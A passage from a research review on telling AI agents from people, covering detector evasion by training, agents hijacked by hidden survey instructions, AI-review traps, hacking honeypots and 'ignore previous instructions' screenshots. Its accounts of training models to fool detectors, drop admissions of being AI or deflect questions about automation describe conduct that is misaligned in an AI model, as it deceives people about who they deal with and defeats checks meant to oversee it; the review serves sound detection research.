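| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not reported |
| Action imitation, average of five models | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Feature matching, average of five models | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Feature matching did best on the features it had trained on, with the 70-billion-parameter model passing in 90.5% of sessions. But when the classifier used features that the researchers had withheld from training, the average fool rate fell from 66% to 39%. Feature matching was no longer clearly better than action imitation, which did better at two of the five model sizes. When the researchers trained a model on one task and tested it on another, both methods usually failed.

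Centaur did about equally well on both sets of features, so the withheld ones don't seem to have been harder to fake in general. The feature-matched models probably did worse on them because they had learned to match particular measurements. The Paris students did much the same when they corrected only the gaze pattern on their graph.

These figures give a rough idea of what secrecy is worth. Against feature-matched models, the detector caught 34% of sessions when the evader knew the scoring, 61% when it used withheld features and 80% when it used a different task. The study does not give a pass rate for real people, which is needed to say how much a flag means. Suppose 80% of people pass, roughly what an AUC of 0.89 gives if the classifier is equally likely to make either kind of error. The likelihood ratio of a flag would then be:

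untrained commercial agents: 0.975 / 0.20 ≈ 4.9

feature matching, different task: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.0

feature matching, withheld features: 0.61 / 0.20 ≈ 3.0

feature matching, known features: 0.34 / 0.20 = 1.7

For the best model on known features, the ratio would be about 0.5, so a flag would be evidence that the partner was human.

That model's features were 0.40 standard deviations from the human average. The smallest model's were only 0.06 away, yet it passed in only 74% of sessions. The larger model may have been classified as human because it differed from people in the opposite way to untrained models. A classifier trained only on untrained models can make this mistake, much as questioners in the Turing test games chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real person.

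### How far the result can be trusted

Some of the training may have carried over to a different task. The five open models passed in 11% of sessions on average before any training, and in 20% after feature matching on a different task, though the comparison is rough because the classifiers were slightly different. Agrawal, one of the study's authors, therefore goes somewhat too far in the blog post *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* by writing that the gap "fully returns" when a model has to generalise to a different task.

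Agrawal also argues that an AI would have to imitate all of human cognitive psychology to pass reliably. The training experiments used only three text tasks, so they can't show whether that is true. The models learned from one task at a time, using data from about 50 people, while a determined evader could train on dozens at once.

Centaur's results suggest that such broad training might help a model pass. It did not learn from the detector, yet it passed in more than 40% of sessions on both sets of features. Keeping the scoring secret protects against someone who trains a model on a leaked probe, but less so against someone who trains one on human behaviour in general. However, Centaur's training data may have included tasks much like these three, so it could do worse on an unfamiliar one.

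The human data came from a single pool of online workers, so nobody knows how often the detector would flag, say, older people or people who rarely use a computer. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in showing that human verification is possible. But the study reports how badly the detector did against the authors' best attack, which is a reason to take it seriously. An independent team that trained a model on many tasks would provide a better test.

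### Text detectors as training targets

Researchers have trained models to evade passive text detectors for longer, and their experiments show what can happen when an evader has access to the test.

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had a small model write pairs of texts, used a detector to pick the more human-looking text in each pair, and trained the model to prefer that kind of text. One detector's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.63 with little loss in writing quality. When the researchers let the model change more, the AUC fell to about 0.3, meaning the detector usually rated the machine's text as more human than real human text.

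Training can weaken detection more at the low false alarm rates that matter in practice. In a test with creative writing, a commercial detector that flagged 1% of human texts caught 89% of the original model's texts. It caught 32% after the model had been through one round of training and 23% after two, although its AUC was still 0.71. On the forum where one partner in a hundred is an AI, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 47% to 19%.

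Evading one detector did not always help against others. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model to evade the detector Winston AI, that detector's AUC dropped to 0.20, but the median AUC across the five detectors tested rose from 0.75 to 0.78. Training against another detector, Originality, lowered both its AUC and the median to 0.62. Nicks and colleagues suggest that the detectors hardest to fool rely on features that other good detectors also use. A moderator who keeps a second detector private would therefore benefit most if that detector worked on a different principle from the public one.

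Later studies report both larger and smaller drops in detector performance. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that training models towards a human writing style lowered performance by 5 to 35 percentage points on average. One detector had caught 99% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones. After the models were trained, it caught fewer than 20% of machine texts.

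By contrast, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, found that their detector largely withstood an attack designed to evade it. They collected machine-written essays that the detector had missed after they were rewritten, and trained GPT-4o to rewrite other essays in the same way. The detector still caught 93.2% of these rewritten essays, at a setting that flagged 3.4% of human essays. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, and they ran only one round of training, while an evader could run more. Essays also give a detector more text to analyze than a chat message does.

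*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) helps explain why some detectors still work after models are trained to evade them. The researchers trained models against a detector that measures how predictable each word is, and its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35. The AUC of a detector that compares writing styles fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and this detector did just as well when the researchers trained models against it directly. However, it had 100 samples from the untrained model to compare against, which a moderator might not have. The researchers argue that there is no general human style for a model to learn, because each person writes differently.

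The researchers then trained a system to rewrite machine text in a particular person's style and avoid detection. No detector they tried could reliably recognise a single Reddit comment from it, but detection improved with more comments from the same source. Five comments were enough to detect a model trained only against the word-predictability detector, while the style-copying system remained undetected up to about 50. On blogs, which it had not been trained on, five posts were enough to detect it.

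This is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem about pooling samples. It also gives a forum moderator, who can read an account's whole history, an advantage over a stranger in a short chat.

### Learning from human conversation

An evader doesn't need access to a detector to become harder to detect. Training on ordinary human writing can be enough.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned four models on up to 2,000 tweets about random topics, without trying to evade any particular detector. The best detector, which was trained on each model's own output, identified 99.9% of tweets correctly when they came from people or ordinary GPT-4o. With the fine-tuned GPT-4o, it got 71.6% right. The accuracy of the commercial detector GPTZero dropped from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than guessing, and that of human readers dropped from 61.2% to 53.9%.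 Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

Training a detector on a similar model helps only partly. For one small model, detectors were 86% accurate when trained on the model's own tweets, 78% when trained on tweets from a closely related model, and 56% when trained on tweets from the version without fine-tuning. A moderator who knows which company's model an impersonator started from may therefore learn little about the fine-tuned version.

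In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 real chats between people and ChatGPT to train models to write the person's side of a conversation. Developers normally train models to write the assistant's side, but the researchers wanted realistic simulated users for testing assistants. Pangram's AI-text detector rated real people's opening messages 90% likely to be human on average. It rated those from the trained models 77% to 81%, and those from ordinary assistants told to act like a user 0% to 3%. The detector was trained mostly on text written by assistants, so one trained on text from simulated users might do much better.

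Seeming human to people is different from passing a detector. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) searched transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party games for traits that distinguished the humans, such as short, casual replies. They then trained models to score higher on these traits. In side-by-side chats in which the model played a patient, people picked the trained version as more human in 61.8% of comparisons, against 53.6% for the original. The comparisons were between chatbots, so they don't show how often people would pick the model over a real person.

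The training also made the model's replies more alike in several ways, including how brief and casual they were. This similarity could expose a group of accounts, just as Westwood's survey agent could be detected because none of its personas admitted to knowing FORTRAN.

Studies of longer-lasting differences disagree in emphasis. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports that machine text remained clearly distinguishable after the researchers adjusted the models to resemble people, especially in how it expressed emotion. Making the text more human also tended to make it less faithful to the intended meaning. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) describes the same results as showing clear gains from fine-tuning. These accounts are compatible because a model can improve a lot and still be detectable. A model can also evade a detector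 without writing like a person. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), a model trained against a detector often succeeded by using simpler language.

### Do trained refusals and admissions survive?

None of these experiments trained a model specifically to pass refusal probes or to deny being an AI, and it isn't clear whether anyone has published one that did. But some of the experiments accidentally changed related behaviors.

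In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three models to sound more natural. The ordinary versions sometimes said things like "I am just a language model", but the fine-tuned ones avoided such phrases. People chose the fine-tuned versions as the more human-like about 80% to 90% of the time. The experiment didn't test what the models would say if someone sincerely asked whether they were AIs.

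Naous and colleagues tested another habit, being helpful. A model playing a user asked a multiple-choice question, and the other party said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. Ordinary assistants often dropped the user role and answered. GPT-4o did so in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for the larger of the two models trained on the human side of chats. That model wasn't trained to resist this trick, but it had learned from the messages of people, who usually ask a question because they don't know the answer.

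The same study suggests a more basic problem for refusal probes. Naous and colleagues got better results starting from a base model, which has had no post-training, than from a finished assistant. Refusals come mostly from post-training, so someone who wants a model to pass as human could start with a base model and have no refusal habit to remove.

Training could also target refusals, as Rmus and colleagues targeted stickiness. If a model refused each request as often as people do, its refusals would not distinguish it from a person. A useful experiment would train a model on one set of refusal probes and test it on another, with people answering both sets. New requests should still expose a model that had learned only to handle particular ones, but they would not expose one that had stopped refusing altogether or had never refused.

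Refusal probes are probably easier to defeat than process features, because an operator can spot a refusal in the transcript but will find it much harder to notice that the model switches decks slightly too often.

### Fresh probes and the cost to each side

Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually, so that an evader never has a fixed target. Their results show that each new task should measure something earlier ones didn't. A card game with different pictures on the cards would still measure stickiness, so a model trained on the old game might pass it. The same applies to Dgani and colleagues' idea of rotating questions about judgement.

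The questioner has to try every new task on people to find out how often it wrongly flags them as AI. If none of 300 people fails, the false alarm rate is probably below 1%. At the $15 an hour that Hasan and colleagues paid participants, trying a one-minute task on 300 people would cost about $75, before recruitment fees. The questioner would also have to make sure the participants weren't using AI, since nearly half of Gressel and colleagues' online workers were.

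An evader who learns about the task can respond by spending even less. Data from 50 people, about as many as each trained model learned from, would cost $12.50 at the same rate. Training also takes little computing power, since Rmus and colleagues did all of theirs on a single high-end graphics processor. A new probe therefore gives the questioner an advantage only until the evader notices it, works out what it measures and trains another model.

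How quickly a model learns to pass depends on what the questioner reveals. Nicks and colleagues found that fewer than 10,000 queries, typically costing less than $150, were enough to train a model to evade a detector. But their detectors scored each text, so the model could learn which of any two texts looked more human. A moderator who only bans accounts reveals much less, because two accounts can be compared only if one is banned and the other isn't.

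Suppose an evader needs 5,000 such comparisons, the number that 10,000 scores would give. If the agent passes 2.5% of the time, as the untrained commercial agents did on average, only about 5% of pairs will have one pass and one failure, so the evader would need roughly 200,000 accounts. If the agent already passes half the time, 20,000 accounts would be enough. Hiding the scores is therefore most useful while agents rarely pass. Banning accounts in batches, weeks after the test, would slow the evader further by making it harder to tell which conversation had exposed each account.

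Evasion can also make each message take longer to generate. The style-copying system took 5.6 seconds per text, about ten times as long as a model trained against a single detector. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that this makes large-scale use more expensive. That might matter to someone running a million spam accounts, but in a romance scam, a six-second reply would still look fast for a human.

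## Agents in real surveys and other field evidence

Online surveys pay strangers small sums for unsupervised answers, so they are an obvious place to use AI agents. Researchers have also looked for impersonators there more than in most other places. Surveys leave less room for follow-up questions than chats, but they can record how respondents type and click as well as what they answer.

### Nine agents take the same survey

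Rilla and colleagues used a survey about attitudes to AI that they had written for people. In late 2025, 3,242 Americans completed it on Prolific for £0.75 each. In early 2026, the researchers ran nine agents through it 40 times each. Three were "open" agents, which paired a free model on the researchers' computer with a free browser extension. Two were "mixed" agents, which used the same extension with a commercial model. The other four were closed commercial products, such as OpenAI's GPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet.

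The survey contained 16 pass-or-fail checks. Every agent failed at least one, but no check caught all nine reliably.

| Check | Open agents caught | Mixed agents caught | Closed agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction to mention mango ice cream | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Any attempt to paste text | 0% | 0% | 100% for two, 0% for two |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 8–30% | 0% | 100% for two, 60% and 0% for the others |
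| Invisible tick box | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
| Question about using AI | 0% | 0% and 40% | 0–8% |

The planted instruction to name mango as a favourite ice cream flavour was on the feedback page, in a box too small to display it. The open and mixed agents followed it in all 200 runs, despite being prompted to treat embedded commands as nonsense. The closed agents never did, perhaps because they also look at screenshots, in which the text doesn't appear. Agents followed two similar instructions, to write a text about dark chocolate or smoked paprika instead of a word association, in only one run in total. These instructions differed from the mango one in wording, position and how the researchers hid them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

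Three checks together would have caught all 360 runs: the mango instruction for the open and mixed agents, the paste log for Comet and GPT Agent, and reCAPTCHA for the other two. But that combination is easy to pick with hindsight, and Rilla and colleagues don't report how often people failed the checks. The paste log could also flag people. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys on other topics and found that at least 10% of the respondents they did not suspect of using AI had copied or pasted something.

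Free text seemed to separate agents from people best. The researchers turned each written answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how far each agent's average lay from the human average. The typical distance was about 21 for open agents, 17 for mixed ones and 16 for closed ones, much larger than for timing or for ratings on a scale. However, this measure adds up the squared differences over all 1,024 numbers for a text, but over only one for a completion time. A difference of half a standard deviation on every number gives a distance of 16 for a text and 0.5 for a completion time. Free text may well be the best evidence, but showing that would require a classifier with a measured false alarm rate.

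Nobody fine-tuned these agents or adjusted them to pass the checks, so a determined operator could presumably do better. Money wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since the open agents cost only electricity once the computer was running and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey.

### Agents that refuse or own up

Rilla and colleagues had to drop one agent because it refused on ethical grounds to take the survey, however they worded the prompt. Xu and Malkin saw many more refusals in February 2026, when they sent three commercial browser agents to a survey about drones a total of 270 times. Google's Gemini agent refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 surveys and Perplexity's agent 28. Claude refused every time the survey included a request not to use AI.

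The agents completed the survey less often when asked to avoid detection. With the prompt "Fill out the survey for me", Perplexity completed the ordinary version in all ten attempts and Claude in five. When the prompt asked them to complete it naturally "without being detected", Perplexity completed it twice and Claude three times. Such refusals protect the survey but give the researcher nothing to flag, because the agent never appears as a respondent.

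The agents admitted using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, and one Claude run added in the feedback box that an AI agent had filled out the survey. Perplexity's agent admitted it in 27 of 28 surveys here but in only about 8% of the runs by Rilla and colleagues, whose prompt gave it a persona and told it to deflect questions about being automated. The surveys differed in other ways, but the contrast fits what *RealityTest* found when it added one sentence to a system prompt. A question about AI use is still easy to add and worth including.

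### Attention checks

Survey designers have long used attention checks, such as "select 'strongly agree' to show that you are reading", to catch careless people. These checks work poorly on agents because developers train agents to follow instructions. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models through a mock survey 600 times. The models passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page every time. The web page's code helped them by labelling each field with its type and possible answers, so they didn't have to work out what to click.

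*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared seven methods on 125 people and on five agents that each took a survey 25 times. Gordon works for Prolific, which offers the most successful method to its customers.

| Method | Agents caught | People flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own check for automated browsers | 100% | 0% | can't be calculated |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 24 |
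| reCAPTCHA | 96% | 7% | 14 |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% | 1.5 |

Browser monitoring did far better than most question-based checks. The result for reverse shibboleths is especially discouraging, since 31% of people failed here, compared with only 1.4% on a similar check in person. Gordon's questions may have been easier, or people at home may have looked up the answers. Either way, the false alarm rate in a supervised room is a poor guide to the rate for the same kind of question online.

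Prolific's check flagged none of the 125 people, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%.

### Answers that people paste in

A person can also take a survey and ask a chatbot for some of the answers, which seems to be more common than full automation. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* reports signs of AI use in up to 45% of submissions to its authors' own studies, including the remark "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

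In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin looked for survey respondents who were using AI. They flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

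One of their questions asked whom the respondent would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, compared with only one of the other 153 respondents. Six of those 16 chose Alan Turing. The likelihood ratio for choosing a scientist or technologist would be about 53, higher than any in Gordon's table except that of Prolific's own check. But 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk and 145 of the other 153 from Prolific, so the question may partly distinguish MTurk users from Prolific users.

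AI-written answers are harder to recognise when the model imitates a particular person. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before 2020, had a model describe each respondent's style and habits, and had an agent answer as that person. The best existing text detectors averaged an AUC of only 0.61. A simple score based on a respondent's whole set of answers reached 0.75, using the shortest answer, the variation in length, the number of questions answered and how closely the answers stuck to the questions. People skip optional questions and write two-word answers when they're bored, which the agents tended not to do. In a survey on mental health, agents typically answered ten open questions, while people answered two.

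At a 5% false alarm rate, this score caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for the text detectors. Its average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when the prompt let agents skip questions and told them to keep answers short. Like refusal, diligence is a trained habit that an operator can notice and correct.

### How common are the agents?

Westwood calls the threat to online survey research "potentially existential" and argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he showed only that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. They say that to make money, the agent would also have to remain active on a platform that keeps a history of each account, checks its device and looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also complain that Westwood has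 withheld his code, so nobody else can test his agent.

The five disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their argument is sound, since his experiment didn't include any account histories, but it has a limit. An agent doesn't need to build a history if a real person with a good record lets it use their account.

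Westwood's experiment can't show how many agents are already taking surveys. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms with an automated browser check in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, more like those of old scripted bots than of language models. Three chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

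Prolific funded this study and built the check. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because the company hasn't let outside researchers use the tool.

Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, whose *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* included the in-person trial of a reverse shibboleth, got higher figures with their own set of tests. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed on seven online platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If people online also fail 2.4% of the time and the tests catch every agent, the share of agents is

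(6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 4% on the best platform

(41 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 40% on the worst

If people at home fail 6% of the time, the best platform has no agents and the worst still has 37%. The low estimates therefore depend almost entirely on the false alarm rate. The same is true of Gordon and colleagues' figures, where a check that wrongly flagged one person in a hundred would explain every detection outside MTurk. Such a check would have about a 28% chance of flagging nobody in a trial of 125 people.

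The two studies may also be counting different things, because a person who asks a chatbot for help could fail a test of knowledge and still pass a check for automated browsers.

These estimates can serve as base rates for the probes described earlier. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct, with each probe's likelihood ratio in brackets.

| Share of respondents who are agents | Attention checks (2.3) | Reverse shibboleth, in-person figures (28) | Eleven questions about judgement, newest models (36) |
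|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 22% | 27% |
| 4% | 9% | 54% | 60% |
| 16% | 30% | 84% | 87% |
| 40% | 60% | 95% | 96% |

If Gordon and colleagues are right, even the best of these probes would flag more real people than agents on most platforms. On the worst platforms, most flagged respondents would be agents, but a researcher who found that 40% of a sample was automated would probably switch to another platform.

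High estimates of bot responses warrant some caution. The main example in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* is a 2022 paper that attributed less than 3% of its questionnaire responses to humans. According to later papers, most poor answers of this kind came from people.

An independent test of the detectors would help more than further argument. Slides from a 2026 conference, published by Quirk's (2026), describe a planned contest in which companies submit detection tools, attackers submit agents, and judges at MIT hold the record of which responses came from agents. The contest will weight hits and false alarms equally, which is fair for ranking tools. But where only one respondent in a hundred is an agent, a one-point increase in the false alarm rate causes about a hundred times as many errors as a one-point increase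 in the miss rate.

### A phrase drawn at random

Planted instructions can avoid much of this uncertainty, because the tester can limit false alarms without knowing how people write. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that the ICML organisers adapted.

In one version, the organisers draw a phrase at random from a list of N phrases and hide an instruction in the paper to begin the review with it. Now take a review that a person wrote without AI. Its opening can match at most one phrase on the list, and the writer's choice had nothing to do with the draw. So, whatever the person wrote,

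P(false alarm) ≤ 1/N

One list contains 1,200 ordinary openings, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". Another contains 109,989 invented citations, made by combining 9,999 surnames with 11 years. The models Rao and colleagues tested included the invented citation 98.6% of the time on average when the instruction was in white text on a white page. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them.

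This protects innocent people better than an ordinary CIT, in which the true answer may also be the most obvious guess. Reviewers favor some openings much more than others, but nobody's habits influence the draw, so a popular opening is no more likely to be the one in the PDF.

A conference has to check thousands of reviews at once. If people wrote 10,000 reviews and each happened to start with one of the 1,200 openings, about eight would match the organisers' draw by chance. Rao and colleagues therefore count how often the listed phrases occur across all the reviews before checking which phrases the organisers drew. Dividing that total by the number of phrases on the list gives an upper limit on the chance of any false alarm. If the limit is too high, they set aside reviews or phrases until it is low enough. With the invented citations, a limit of 1% allows 1,099 occurrences.

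At ICML, Agarwal and colleagues flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Fifty-one of them had more than half of their reviews flagged. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders. Staff read every flagged review, because an honest reviewer might quote the hidden text to complain about it. The method had been public for almost the whole review period, so the reviewers it caught were presumably the careless ones.

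NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the instructions asked for phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. The organisers have declined to give details, but if they used the same few phrases everywhere, they lost the guarantee that comes from drawing phrases at random from a long list. The instructions also caused a different sort of false alarm. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who converts papers to Word files before reviewing them, saw the hidden text, assumed that the authors were trying to manipulate the review, and at first rejected the paper.

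A text classifier has no guaranteed false alarm rate. When NeurIPS ran the Pangram detector on 969 position papers, 28.2% got the top score for AI use. Audits had put the detector's false alarm rate below 0.1%, but that figure applies here only if position papers resemble the texts in the audits.

Rilla and colleagues' instruction always asked for "mango". Survey researchers could instead draw an unlikely word at random for each respondent from a list of thousands. The false alarm rate would then have a known limit, even if the trick became widely known.

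### Traps for hacking agents

Computer security researchers use honeypots, decoy servers that exist only to attract attackers. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, planted a message on such servers for anyone who logged in. It was addressed to a language model, with a request to enter the made-up command "cat8193". An ordinary hacking script couldn't follow the request, and a person would need time to read it and type the command, whereas the researchers' own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds.

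In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and the researchers found eight possible AI agents, or about one per million interactions. A probe that wrongly flagged one interaction in 10,000 would have produced about 800 false alarms. The figures run only to January 2025, so they don't show how common such agents are now. People may also obey the message meant to detect agents. One attacker who obeyed it often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person who went along with it.

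Newer models increasingly resist planted instructions, so *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses traps that don't require the agent to act against its interests. A decoy service holds passwords that an attacker would want, but first requires the visitor to state which model it is and write a short record explaining the change it is requesting. The agent complies to get the passwords, and the way it writes helps to identify it. The system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

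The traps also test the software around the model, some of which replaces passwords with a mask before the model sees them. The agent then tries to log in with the mask, which a person copying the password from the screen would have no reason to do. This is among the signs in this section closest to an involuntary reaction, because neither the model nor its prompt produces it. But an operator who knows about the trap can change the software.

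Like Lykken's second experiment, the main trial assumed that the right answer was on the list, so it doesn't show how often the traps would misclassify a human hacker as a model.

### Screenshots and job interviews

Many people know of refusal and override probes only from anecdotes. Social media users post screenshots in which an apparently human account, told to ignore its previous instructions, replies with a poem or a recipe. Recruiters describe job applicants they suspected of working for North Korea who hung up when asked to insult Kim Jong Un.

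These screenshots are best read like case reports in medicine, which describe one patient and can suggest that something is possible. We can't estimate a hit rate or a false alarm rate from them, because people don't post the attempts where nothing happens. Suppose 1,000 people try the override on accounts that all belong to humans, and 2% of the owners play along for fun. That would produce 20 screenshots that appear to expose a bot, all of them false alarms. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and hardly anyone checks afterwards who was running the account.

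The interview question is also limited as evidence about AI because it targets a person, relying on a fear of punishment that a language model doesn't have. An AI taking the interview might insult Kim without hesitation, or decline to insult any politician. Interviewers could improve the question by adding control items. If they asked for a rude remark about three or four leaders in turn, only someone who balked at Kim alone would stand out. Even then, an applicant with relatives in North Korea might have an innocent reason to refuse.

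### Checking identity instead of asking questions

Rilla and colleagues recommend that platforms verify identities and accounts more strictly, as well as analysing free text. CloudResearch says it already requires a government ID and a matching selfie before anyone can take surveys on its Connect platform. It acknowledges that an operator could use stolen identities or hijacked accounts, but argues that this is much harder on a large scale. Verasight says it limits how many surveys each person can take, which also limits what an agent could earn from one account.

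Personhood credentials are a proposed way for people to prove they are human without showing a passport to every forum they join. A trusted body, such as a government office, would check once that someone is a real person and issue them a single digital credential. They could then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold one, without revealing their name or letting websites link their activity across sites. A website could allow one account per credential, so someone who wanted a thousand fake users would need a thousand people's credentials.

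This reverses Stanford HAI's rule for bots, because the token would identify people instead of machines, and a scammer couldn't invent one so easily. It would disadvantage people who have no documents or don't trust the issuer, since they would look like machines on any site that required a credential.

Passports and credentials don't show who is typing. An account's owner can lend or sell it, or log in and let an agent do the rest. The 506 reviewers whom ICML caught were real people working under their own names, and all of them would have passed an identity check.
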